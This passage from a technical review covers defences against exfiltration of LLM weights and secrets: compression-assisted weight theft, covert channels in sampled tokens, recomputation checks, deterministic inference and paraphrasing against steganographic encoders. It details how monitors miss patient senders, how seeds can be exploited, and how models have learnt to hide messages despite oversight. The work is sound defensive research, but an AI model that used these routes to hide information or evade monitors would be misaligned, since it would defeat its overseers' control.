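The guarantee limits the number of bits that leave, but a thief may not need all of the original ones. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that ordinary compression methods have to keep models fast to run, which has limited them to shrinking models to about a quarter of their original size. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

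The method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared list of patterns. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. On Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, this cut the storage to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data, the copy scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model given the same training from random weights scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the copy's performance depended on the stolen weights.

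Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Dividing the times in the table by 14 reduces ten days to 17 hours and 26 days to less than two days. The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, and still lost 5 points at 3 bits, although it got only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, but they based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not run the compressed model to see whether it worked.

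A developer should not treat any of these figures as a limit, because better compression may appear. The minimum time to steal a useful model is therefore an estimate, even when the cap on outgoing data is certain.

Brown and colleagues also model a thief who hides the weights in answers to fake user accounts. The time in days is

T = Mc / (ENs),

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the output per account per day, N the number of accounts, and s the share of the output that can hide data. For a model like GPT-4, they assume 2.88 × 10¹³ bits of weights, 200,000 accounts that each receive 240,000 bits of text a day, and s = 0.1. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days. With 32-fold compression, it takes 188. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the thief each day, the thief's chance of success rises from 0.2% to 83%. If each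 account also receives one image a day, the time falls from 188 days to less than four.

The value of s overestimates how much the thief can hide in ordinary prose. It allows about 3.6 hidden bits per token, almost six times the entropy that Pang and Bai measured for Llama 3's answers to instructions. But the fake accounts can request unpredictable text, such as random passwords, which can hide much more. The images matter more than either kind of text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, and limiting the data that passes between them.

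Attempts to make weights harder to compress have had little effect so far. Extra training raised the compressed size by 3% to 10%. Greenblatt proposed regularly rearranging a model's internal parts so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. Brown and colleagues studied a related scheme and found that a thief can easily undo the changes in a single layer, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

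### What developers and standards have adopted

RAND listed physical limits on the bandwidth between a model's weights and the outside world as one of the measures needed against the most capable attackers, and warned that such measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. It concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet protect an internet-connected model from those attackers.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its model weights. The controls look for unusual outgoing traffic, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, but did not claim that they already were. The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.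 In the accompanying report, Anthropic calls the controls more experimental than its other measures and says that it may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. The controls are part of a security standard that does not cover state attackers who specifically target the company.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for "Security Level 5", RAND's term for security that could plausibly withstand the world's most capable cyber powers. More than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, are helping to develop the standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Their involvement does not commit any laboratory to following it.

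The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which has 43 controls and a target date of 2028 or 2029, confines model weights to enclaves. Each enclave is within a single building and has a limit on outgoing bandwidth. Transfers that exceed the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several distant sites, because the sites would have to exchange far more data than the limit allows.

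## Fixing the random choices and checking outputs by recomputation

Even under an egress limit, a tampered server can fill every permitted bit with stolen data. A checker can leave it far less room by recomputing the output on a trusted machine and comparing the results. This works because the prompt, model and seed together determine nearly every token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used this method to calculate how much data a tampered server could still hide.

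### Replaying an answer

Their system works in five steps:

1. A gateway between the server and its users logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the exact version of the model and code.
2. A random process that the server cannot predict selects some of the logged answers.
3. An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model reads the prompt and the answer together, and computes the token probabilities at every position in one pass.
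4. It applies the seed to find the token that an honest server should have picked at each position, then scores the actual token by how easily numerical noise could have produced it.
5. Security staff investigate if the scores differ too much from those of honest traffic.

The trusted machine reads the server's answer instead of writing its own, so one mismatch does not invalidate all later comparisons. Reading is also 3 to 10 times faster than writing, so checking every answer would take very roughly 10% to 33% of the computing needed to write the answers.

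The simplest rule is to reject answers with too many mismatches, but the sender can still hide a lot of information. If the checker tolerates mismatches at 2% of positions, the sender can put any token in each of them, which conveys about 17 bits, and can also encode information in the choice of positions. Together these give 0.48 bits per token, most of the 0.62 bits of entropy that Pang and Bai measured for Llama 3. The checker therefore has to consider how plausible each mismatch is.

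### Why about 2% of tokens stay open

Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch of requests the GPU is processing at that moment. Changing the order can slightly change the sum, because the GPU rounds as it adds. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though the software always took the top-scoring token. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their internal sub-networks, can vary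 further because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks they use.

Noise changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. Suppose the model scores "begin" at 1 and "start" at 0, and the seed adds 0.30 to the first and 1.29 to the second. "Begin" wins by 1.30 to 1.29, and a small rounding error could reverse the result. It could not reverse a gap of 0.5. With this method of sampling, the chance that the top two totals are within a small distance ε of each other is about

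ε × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. The sum is 0.39 for "begin" and "start", and it never exceeds 1. For a given level of noise, near-ties therefore stay rare even in a list of random passwords, where the entropy ceiling is very high. A checker who knows the seed can remove most of the hidden capacity from unpredictable text too.

In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found mismatches in 0.40% to 1.75% of honestly generated tokens across four models. Between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch, so rejecting every such answer would be impractical.

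Much of the noise comes from how a service runs the model. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and arranged the answers in a tree that branched wherever the answers diverged. About 5% of the points had two continuations, and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, only 0.2% of points branched.

### Turning mismatches into a limit on bits

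For a sampler that adds random values to the scores, the plausibility score is

ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)).

Δ is how far the actual token's total falls below the winner's, σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. With σ = 0.01, Φ is 24% when Δ = 0.01 and practically zero when Δ = 0.5.

The checker accepts tokens that score above a threshold. The accepted-set ceiling described earlier then applies, so a position where the checker would accept A tokens can carry at most log₂ A bits. The sets are much smaller here because the checker knows the seed. The limit holds even if the noise model is wrong, because an inaccurate score causes false alarms without changing how many tokens the checker accepts.

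The scores did turn out to be inaccurate in places. About 0.1% of the tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B had sampled correctly received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model itself ranks a token before any randomness, and sorted tokens into three classes:

- safe, if the token scores above the threshold;
- suspicious, if it scores below the threshold but is among roughly the model's top eight, in which case they count it as 3 bits;
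- dangerous, if it fails both tests, in which case they count it as a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations in up to 500 tokens, at temperature 1. The software sampled each token from the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of 50. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which the researchers describe as a slowdown of at least 200 times. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse on the three models they tested this way.

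The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The graphs show the rate in percent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. The rate is per token, so at 0.01% about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a token wrongly labelled dangerous, and at 1% nearly all of them would.

### What the 0.5% is a share of

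The 0.5% is a share of the raw ceiling. Rinberg and colleagues put this at about 16 bits per token. Qwen3's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens makes it slightly more than 17, so the remaining capacity is up to

0.005 × 17.2 = 0.086 bits per token.

That is enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 3,000 tokens, or ten answers of 300 tokens.

The 200-fold slowdown is therefore relative to a server that sends gibberish, which a much simpler filter would catch. A careful sender is already limited to the 0.62 to 1.56 bits per token that Pang and Bai measured, and the check slows that sender by a factor of roughly 7 to 18. The paper's example is a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes of text a day. The check extends the minimum time to steal the model from about one day to more than 200, but the one-day figure assumes that every bit of text is stolen data.

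The 0.5% limit also assumes that suspicious tokens remain rare. The headline graph includes only settings that label fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens suspicious. If the checker notes such tokens but takes no action, a tampered server can use them at every position and hide about 3 bits in each, or 17% of the raw ceiling. A firm limit therefore needs a cap on suspicious tokens. Even with a cap of 0.5%, the sender's choice of where to use them can carry up to another 0.045 bits per token, which the paper's sum leaves out. Including it could raise the limit to about 0.13 bits per token, enough to leak a key in 2,000 tokens.

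### The three theorems

Rinberg and colleagues also prove three general limits, numbered 5.1 to 5.3 in the latest version. The numerical tests below do not appear in the paper.

Theorem 5.1 allows the receiver to know the seed. The checker accepts an answer of ℓ tokens only if its probability, given the prompt and seed, is at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold the checker picks. The half of the theorem that limits the sender to hiding at most τ bits per token is sound, by the same counting argument used earlier for the check on total information.

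The theorem's other half limits how often the checker rejects an honest answer. With a vocabulary of V tokens, this probability is at most

V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ).

The formula guarantees nothing about false alarms at any useful threshold. Its upper bound on their probability is below 1 only if τ exceeds log₂ V, about 17 bits when V = 150,000, and at that point the check no longer restricts anything. With τ = 1 and the same V, the bound for a one-token answer is 75,000.

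A cruder argument limits how many honest answers a checker would reject. If 2% of tokens are equally likely to be either of two candidates and the rest are certain, an honest answer contains an average of 0.02 bits of information per token once the seed is known. Information cannot be negative, so at most a fifth of honest answers can contain more than five times that average. A checker who sets τ at 0.1 would therefore reject at most 20% of honest answers, and probably far fewer on real traffic.

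Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 assume that the receiver does not know the seed, and that the seed is too long for the server to send in the answer. They also simplify the check by assuming that each position is open with probability p. The checker permits q tokens at an open position and only one at any other. Rinberg and colleagues estimate from the experiments that p = 0.02 and q = 2.

Theorem 5.2 makes the strongest demands on the system. The server must commit to each token before a trusted machine releases the random number for the next. The limit in bits per token is

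log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. For p = 0.02 and q = 2, this gives 1 − 0.14 − 0 = 0.86 bits per token, more than the entropy of ordinary Llama 3 answers. The formula cannot be right in general. If p is 0, the sender has no choice anywhere, but the formula gives a full bit per token. If p is 0.5, the sender controls half the positions, but the formula gives zero.

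The formula wrongly assumes that a forced token is always the opposite of what the sender wanted. A receiver who knew that could reverse it. Suppose instead that a forced token looks like a fair coin toss to a receiver without the seed. An output token then differs from the sender's choice 49% of the time, and the capacity is 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token. This figure depends on the token-by-token release, because a sender who knew in advance which positions were open could plan around the forced ones and approach 0.02 bits per token.

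Theorem 5.3 replaces the token-by-token release with a limit on how long the server can search for favourable answers. It bounds the leak at (p + δ) log₂ q bits per token, where δ is a small safety margin. For the same values, this is 0.02 bits per token plus the margin. The proof relies on a lemma that a limited search cannot find an answer with many more open positions than average, but the lemma fails as printed. At each open position, a server can look ahead along both branches and take the one that reaches another open position sooner. This cuts the average gap between open positions from 50 tokens to about 25 and takes only about two look-ups per token. This steering uses up choices that could have carried hidden bits, so the leak need not double, but the proof does not establish the bound.

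Counting the accepted answers avoids this problem. In the simplified model, each accepted opening has on average 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 1.02 accepted next tokens, so an answer of 300 tokens has on average

1.02³⁰⁰ ≈ 380

accepted versions. The answer can raise the chance of guessing a secret by at most 380 times, a leakage of 8.6 bits or 0.029 bits per token. This limit holds even if the receiver knows the seed and the server can search for as long as it likes, provided the server did not choose the seed.

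| Limit, for p = 0.02 and q = 2 | Does the receiver know the seed? | Bits per token | Tokens to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.2 as printed | No | 0.86 | 300 |
| Theorem 5.2 with forced tokens as coin tosses | No | 0.0003 | 890,000 |
| Theorem 5.3, without the margin | No | 0.02 | 12,800 |
| Counting accepted answers | Possibly | 0.029 | 9,000 |

All four rows depend on the 2% estimate, which comes from ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues do not establish how many more open positions an attacker could create by choosing prompts and settings. They also warn that open positions may not be independent, although the simplified model assumes they are. For a real system, an assessor should count the tokens that the checker accepts instead of relying on p and q.

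### Detecting a patient sender

A checker who investigates after the fact needs a rule for combining evidence from many tokens. Rinberg and colleagues leave this rule to whoever runs the system. Using the published thresholds, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, it raised false alarms on 98% to 100% of honest streams, depending on the model. It never caught a simulated attacker who did not know the seed, because the attacker always picked tokens that the model ranked highly and none of them counted as dangerous. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this attacker hid an estimated 0.12 bits per token, more than the 0.086 in the headline result for the same model.

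Their replacement keeps a running score for the whole stream of answers. The checker first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch with a wide gap, and takes a cautious upper estimate q of that rate. It then starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, and λ is a stake chosen from earlier answers only. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and its absence halves it. Honest traffic gains nothing on average, since 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The probability that its score ever reaches 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing the same again for errors in the estimated rate gives a total false-alarm risk of 1%.

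The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a wide gap. It raised no false alarms in the tests and caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide bits only where honest noise was plausible, and this worked better on noisier models. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor typically caught an attacker hiding 0.026 bits per token after 85 answers. By then the attacker could have sent about 980 bits, or nearly four 256-bit keys.

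The 1% guarantee holds only if the prompts, hardware and software are similar to those used for calibration. An attacker's accomplice may be an ordinary user who chooses the prompts, and unusual prompts could invalidate the estimated rates. The guarantee covers only false alarms and does not limit how much an undetected attacker can leak.

### Making inference deterministic

The open positions would disappear if the server and the checker computed exactly the same numbers. Karvonen and colleagues describe one approach, from Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, in which GPU routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. On a fixed device with fixed software, the checker can then require an exact match. An early version added about 60% overhead to inference.

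*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) avoids that slowdown. It analyzes two widely used inference programs and finds that their results depend on the circumstances of a run, but can be repeated if the checker has enough information to recreate those circumstances. The server can then keep its fast routines, but it must report more, and its report could be incomplete. For example, it could hide a computation by leaving some requests out of its report of a batch.

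Exact matching is harder across different types of GPU, which may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a rule for near-ties, such as taking the alphabetically first of the plausible tokens. This would reduce the sender's choice but not remove it. As with rounding an estimate, two machines can give different answers near the cutoff, here about whether two tokens are close enough to count as tied, and the sender could still choose between tokens at those positions.

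Deterministic inference rules out innocent causes of a mismatch, but a tampered server can still send any output until someone compares it with the correct one. That comparison still requires the logs and the trusted machine.

### Other checks on inference

Karvonen and colleagues developed the same token comparison to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with about a million tokens for each configuration. Within 300 tokens, their method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version with weights compressed to 4 bits. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

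Differences in hardware made the test less sensitive. On matched hardware, the standard test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it no longer could when Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from both A100 and H200 GPUs as honest. A checker who wants a tight limit on hidden bits should therefore use the same type of GPU and the same software as the server.

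A statistical test that ignores the seed is easier to fool than one that uses it. Karvonen and colleagues compared the average improbability of a provider's tokens with that of the original model. A provider running a compressed model could match the expected average by adjusting the temperature, and detection fell almost to chance. The seed-based test still detected the compressed model. A hidden message can also pass a test that ignores the seed, because many different texts have the right statistics.

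Other methods compare the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. *TOPLOC* condenses them into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens and reports perfect detection of changed models, prompts and precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold failed on small changes such as compressed weights. Their version of the fingerprint detected 4-bit compression within 2 tokens.

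However, this kind of fingerprint does not show that the server sampled honestly. A tampered server can choose tokens that encode a hidden message, run the correct model over the finished text, and submit a perfect fingerprint. The fingerprint is also a channel itself, with 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or 64.5 bits per token, so it should go to the checker and not to the user.

Customers can run these checks only if they have the model's weights. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove this requirement by letting the provider show, without revealing the weights, that it performed a calculation correctly. To close the sampling channel, the proof would have to cover the choice of tokens and a seed fixed in advance, as well as the model's calculations.

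Generating proofs still takes far too long. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for each token from Llama-2-7B, or about nine days for a 300-token answer. Another takes 803 seconds to prove each pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. Such proofs also usually contain random values, so sending one to the user could open the same kind of covert channel as a digital signature. The provider can avoid this by sending the proof to a separate checker that reports only whether the proof is valid.

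### What the checker has to trust

The limits apply only if the log contains the text that was actually sent, because a server that can log one answer and send another defeats the scheme. Rinberg and colleagues place the log at the gateway and suggest cryptographic records that reveal later changes to it. The intruder must also be unable to access the trusted machine. That machine does not need to keep up with customers' requests and sends out little more than its results, so it can run simpler software with a very low egress limit.

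Checking outputs at random works well against theft of model weights. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, checking about 460 at random gives a 99% chance of examining at least one that does. Even if every token carried as much data as possible, a thief would need about 1.6 billion answers of 300 tokens each to send a terabyte, so checking one in 10,000 would examine about 160,000 of them.

The same approach does little for small secrets. If the checker examines 1% of answers and an intruder puts a 256-bit key into a single answer, there is a 99% chance that the answer will go unchecked. An unchecked 300-token answer can carry up to the raw ceiling of 5,100 bits. If such secrets are on the server, the checker should examine every answer before releasing it. The faster reading speed makes this practical for some services.

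The paper treats seeds inconsistently. Its main threat model lets an outside attacker choose them, but an appendix assumes that no attacker can influence them. A seed chosen by the user does not by itself leak anything, because the user does not know the secret, though the user could look for seeds that create many open positions. A seed chosen by the server is worse, because a server that can try 1,024 seeds and choose which answer to keep can hide up to 10 bits in an answer that exactly matches its logged seed. The gateway should therefore generate the seed, bind it to the request, and strictly limit retries.

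Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the server has no side channels, so timing, packet sizes and silence need the separate controls described earlier. They did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one propose tokens. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely proposal, which would give a tampered server more tokens to choose from.

### Leaks that recomputation reproduces

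The check limits only the information a server adds to an answer beyond what the prompt, the model and the seed determine. It can protect model weights, encryption keys and other customers' prompts from a tampered server, but it can't protect the diagnosis in the letter if the model has learnt to leak it, because the trusted copy produces the same words.

An agent that obeys a hostile message also passes the check, because the message is part of the logged prompt. A model also passes if an intruder altered its weights before the company made its trusted copy. To expose the leak in the letter, the trusted machine would have to recompute the letter from a prompt without the diagnosis, but then any legitimate sentence that relied on the diagnosis could also fail.

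## Rewriting outputs before release and testing what survives

A trusted copy of the model reproduces the letter's choice between "begin" and "start", but a program can remove that choice by changing every "start" to "begin" before release. The recipient then gets the same word whatever the diagnosis. As before, the program must not see the customer's file.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rewriting rule turns many equivalent wordings into one, as a canonical form does for code or data. Suppose a letter has ten places where either of two phrases would do. The model can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions and hide 10 bits in the choice. A rule that fixes the phrase in all ten places leaves one version and no hidden bits, while a rule that fixes it in only seven leaves 2³ = 8 versions and 3 bits. In general, if the rewritten output can take M distinct forms, it can carry at most log₂ M bits.

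Some tools automatically count a program's possible outputs to get an upper limit on how much it can leak. Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, call this limit coarse, because a program with many possible outputs may still leak little.

For free text, the number of possible results, M, stays enormous. A rule that merged every token in Llama 2's vocabulary with one synonym would lower the raw ceiling only from 15 bits per token to 14, so a 300-token letter could still carry about 4,200 bits. Such a rule provably stops the choices it covers from carrying information, but it keeps the overall limit small only if the set of possible results is small.

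*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, by Alfredo Metere, describes a monitor that limits how much an AI agent can signal through the overall brightness of each image it sends. The monitor shifts the average brightness of each image to one of eight levels, so brightness can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. Metere does not claim to have closed the channel, because giving every image the same brightness would ruin charts and photographs.

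Rules for prose also need exceptions. "Start your application" can become "begin your application", but "start date" cannot become "begin date". Each exception can leave the sender a choice, so the count has to include it.

If applying a rule twice gives the same text as applying it once, a checker can enforce the rule without relying on the program that applied it. The checker runs the rule on the outgoing text and rejects the text if anything changes. Metere's synonym rule has this property. The check has to come last because a later rewriting step could reintroduce the choices that the rule removed.

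### Paraphrasing by a language model

A paraphrasing model can change wordings that a fixed list of rules would miss. But its output is free text, so counting the possible outputs doesn't give a useful limit on how much hidden information gets through. The data-processing inequality guarantees only that a paraphraser without access to the secret adds no information about it. How much it removes depends on the sender's encoding.

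A good paraphraser also keeps the facts, and their choice and order can carry information. If a letter may mention any five of ten relevant facts in any order, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 possible sequences, which can carry 14.9 bits. A paraphraser that keeps every fact in its place preserves all 14.9 bits, however much it changes the wording. Prescribing the facts and their order would remove these bits.

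Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested how well information hidden in different ways survives rewriting. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to summarise invented loan applications while hiding the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, in one of six ways, and to decide each application from the summary alone. The correct decision always matched the nationality, but the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time, so a score above that showed that the model had read the hidden signal.

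An untrained copy of the model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each method. It received a gentle prompt to keep every detail and an aggressive one to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Where the summary hid the nationality | No paraphrase | Gentle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
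| Style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two words | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary raised | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gentle paraphraser reduced reading accuracy to chance for only one of the six signals. The aggressive one disrupted the four signals that concerned form but barely affected the two that concerned content. Heading style was still readable 61% of the time after aggressive paraphrasing, though a rule that writes all headings in one style would have removed that signal completely. A company that paraphrases its outputs should therefore still apply fixed rules afterwards.

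The 38% score in the table also indicates a leak, because a receiver who reversed every answer would be right 62% of the time. Text can still reveal the secret even when a model scores 50%. On the gently paraphrased summaries in the fourth row, the trained model was right half the time, while a model that had never learnt any of the encodings was right about 73% of the time. The untrained model used the applicants' finances, which the trained model had learnt to ignore.

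Anwar and colleagues use this second model as a benchmark. They measure how much better a reader who knows the encoding does than one who does not, and call the difference the steganographic gap. For the favourable or unfavourable readings, the gap was 28 percentage points before paraphrasing and 30 after the aggressive version, so the encoding survived. When the paraphraser damages facts, it affects both readers, so the gap changes less than a single score would. But measuring the gap requires a reader who knows the encoding and a task on which the hidden information helps.

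Uncertainty about what paraphrasing removes makes safety tests that rely on it hard to interpret. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for coded reasoning by paraphrasing the model's written reasoning, then training one copy of an earlier model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If both copies perform equally well, the reasoning may have contained no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases performs worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or merely damaged the reasoning.

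Earlier results were more encouraging. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, found that under the right conditions paraphrasing limited their best encodings to 3 bits per kilobyte of text, though this figure covers only encodings they built themselves. At that rate, a 256-bit key would need about 85 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novella.

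### Estimating the capacity that remains

Since nobody can count a paraphraser's possible results in a useful way, an assessor has to send messages through it and measure what arrives:

1. Build an encoder and a matching decoder, and confirm that messages arrive correctly without the defence. Otherwise a faulty encoder could make the defence look effective.
2. Draw random bits and have the encoder hide them in ordinary outputs.
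3. Run the outputs through the complete defence, with the settings it will have in service. Count a blocked output as an empty one.
4. Decode what comes out, and record each sent bit X with the received bit Y.
5. Estimate the mutual information between X and Y, correct it for the size of the sample, and report the uncertainty.

For the last step, let n(x,y) be the number of times that the sender sent x and the receiver read y, let n(x) and n(y) be the separate totals, and let N be the number of bits sent. The uncorrected estimate is

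Î = Σ (n(x,y)/N) log₂ [N n(x,y) / (n(x) n(y))].

This estimate is too high on average. Even if the defence destroys every message, a receiver who guesses will be right slightly more or less than half the time by chance, and the formula counts either deviation as information.

The Miller-Madow correction compensates for this. A sample makes entropy look too low, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* gives the correction for S possible outcomes, which in bits is to add (S − 1)/(2N ln 2). Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). If there are r possible sent values and c possible received values, correcting all three entropies changes the estimate by

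[(r − 1) + (c − 1) − (rc − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = −(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2).

For single bits, r and c are both 2, so the assessor subtracts 1/(2N ln 2).

Suppose the test sends 1,000 bits, half of them 0 and half 1, and the receiver reads 54% of each correctly. The uncorrected estimate is 0.0046 bits per sent bit, and subtracting the correction of 0.0007 leaves 0.0039. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the receiver's accuracy is 50.9% to 57.1%, which corresponds to between 0.0002 and 0.015 bits per sent bit. The upper end is about sixty times the lower one, so reporting 0.0039 without the range would be misleading.

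Bits from the same text are often not independent, because a rewriter that leaves one text almost unchanged lets all of its bits through. To account for this, Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, drew replies at random from their data, with repeats allowed, and kept everything derived from a reply together. They recalculated the result for 2,000 such samples to see how much it varied.

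In a test by Dimgba and Williams, a decoder returned 1,968 bits after randomised rewriting, of which 54.2% were correct. If the bits were independent, a result this far from 50% would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 tests. But many of the bits came from the same replies, each rewritten three times, so Dimgba and Williams do not treat the result as proof of a leak.

A reported leak of zero also needs an uncertainty range. Metere sets negative corrected estimates to zero, so in a test of 400 bits, half 0s and half 1s, any accuracy between 47.5% and 52.5% would give an estimate of zero. But a measured accuracy of 52.5% is compatible with a true leak of up to 0.016 bits per sent bit.

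Larger alphabets need far more data. The correction is reliable only if the samples greatly outnumber the possible outcomes, according to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014). *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024) gives a sample size that guarantees an estimate within one bit of the truth with 95% confidence: 30,000 or three times the number of combinations of X and Y, whichever is larger. An estimate that can be off by one bit is useless for a channel that carries at most one bit. Complete texts have far too many possible combinations for anyone to estimate the information in them directly by counting.

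The test avoids this problem by reducing each text to the decoder's answer, but that answer may omit information that another decoder could find. A different encoder might also get more through. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the residual capacity, and log₂ M is an upper bound. Sending more bits narrows the range for the encoder and decoder tested, but doesn't show how much other pairs could get through.

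Biondi and colleagues combine both kinds of analysis. They calculate exact probabilities for the parts of a program that an analyst can study in full, sample the rest, and merge the results into one estimate with a confidence interval. An assessor could likewise calculate exact probabilities for the fixed rules and sample only the paraphraser, though the result would still depend on the encoders and decoders in the test.

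### Paraphrasing against a trained encoder

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (ICML 2026) tested paraphrasing against a model trained to hide information in its text. The researchers added a few trainable layers to an existing language model and trained them to hide as much information as possible while keeping the text statistically close to normal. The model hid random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then paraphrased the texts under 13 prompts, ranging from minimal edits to complete restructuring.

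Without paraphrasing, the receiver read 12.8% of the bits wrongly. With it, the error rate rose to 48.7%, close to the 50% of pure guessing. If errors are independent and affect 0s and 1s equally, each sent bit delivers 1 − h(e) bits of information, where e is the error rate and h is the yes-or-no entropy used earlier. This gives

1 − h(0.128) ≈ 0.45 and 1 − h(0.487) ≈ 0.0005.

Paraphrasing therefore reduced the channel about 900-fold, from 0.81 to 0.0009 bits per token. Sending a 256-bit key would take roughly 290,000 tokens instead of 320. This protects keys and model weights well, but protects a single fact much less. A 300-token letter would contain 540 hidden bits. If all of them encoded the same diagnosis, the receiver could identify it about 73% of the time, assuming independent errors.

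The abstract says that paraphrasing "destroys the channel", which would be justified for this decoder if the true error rate were 50%. Distinguishing 48.7% from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 5,700 independent bits, or 45 secrets. The error rate may also have differed between the 13 prompts. If 48.7% is their average, 12 prompts could have given 50% and the other 33%. With that one prompt, 0.08 bits would survive for each bit sent, about 170 times the figure calculated from the average. An assessor should therefore report each prompt separately and judge a defence by the result for the prompt it will use.

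The training rewarded capacity and concealment but did not reward messages for surviving rewriting, so the result may not apply to a sender trained against a paraphraser. Dimgba and Williams cite experiments in which models learnt to keep communicating despite both oversight and paraphrasing.

### Fifteen encoders against one monitor

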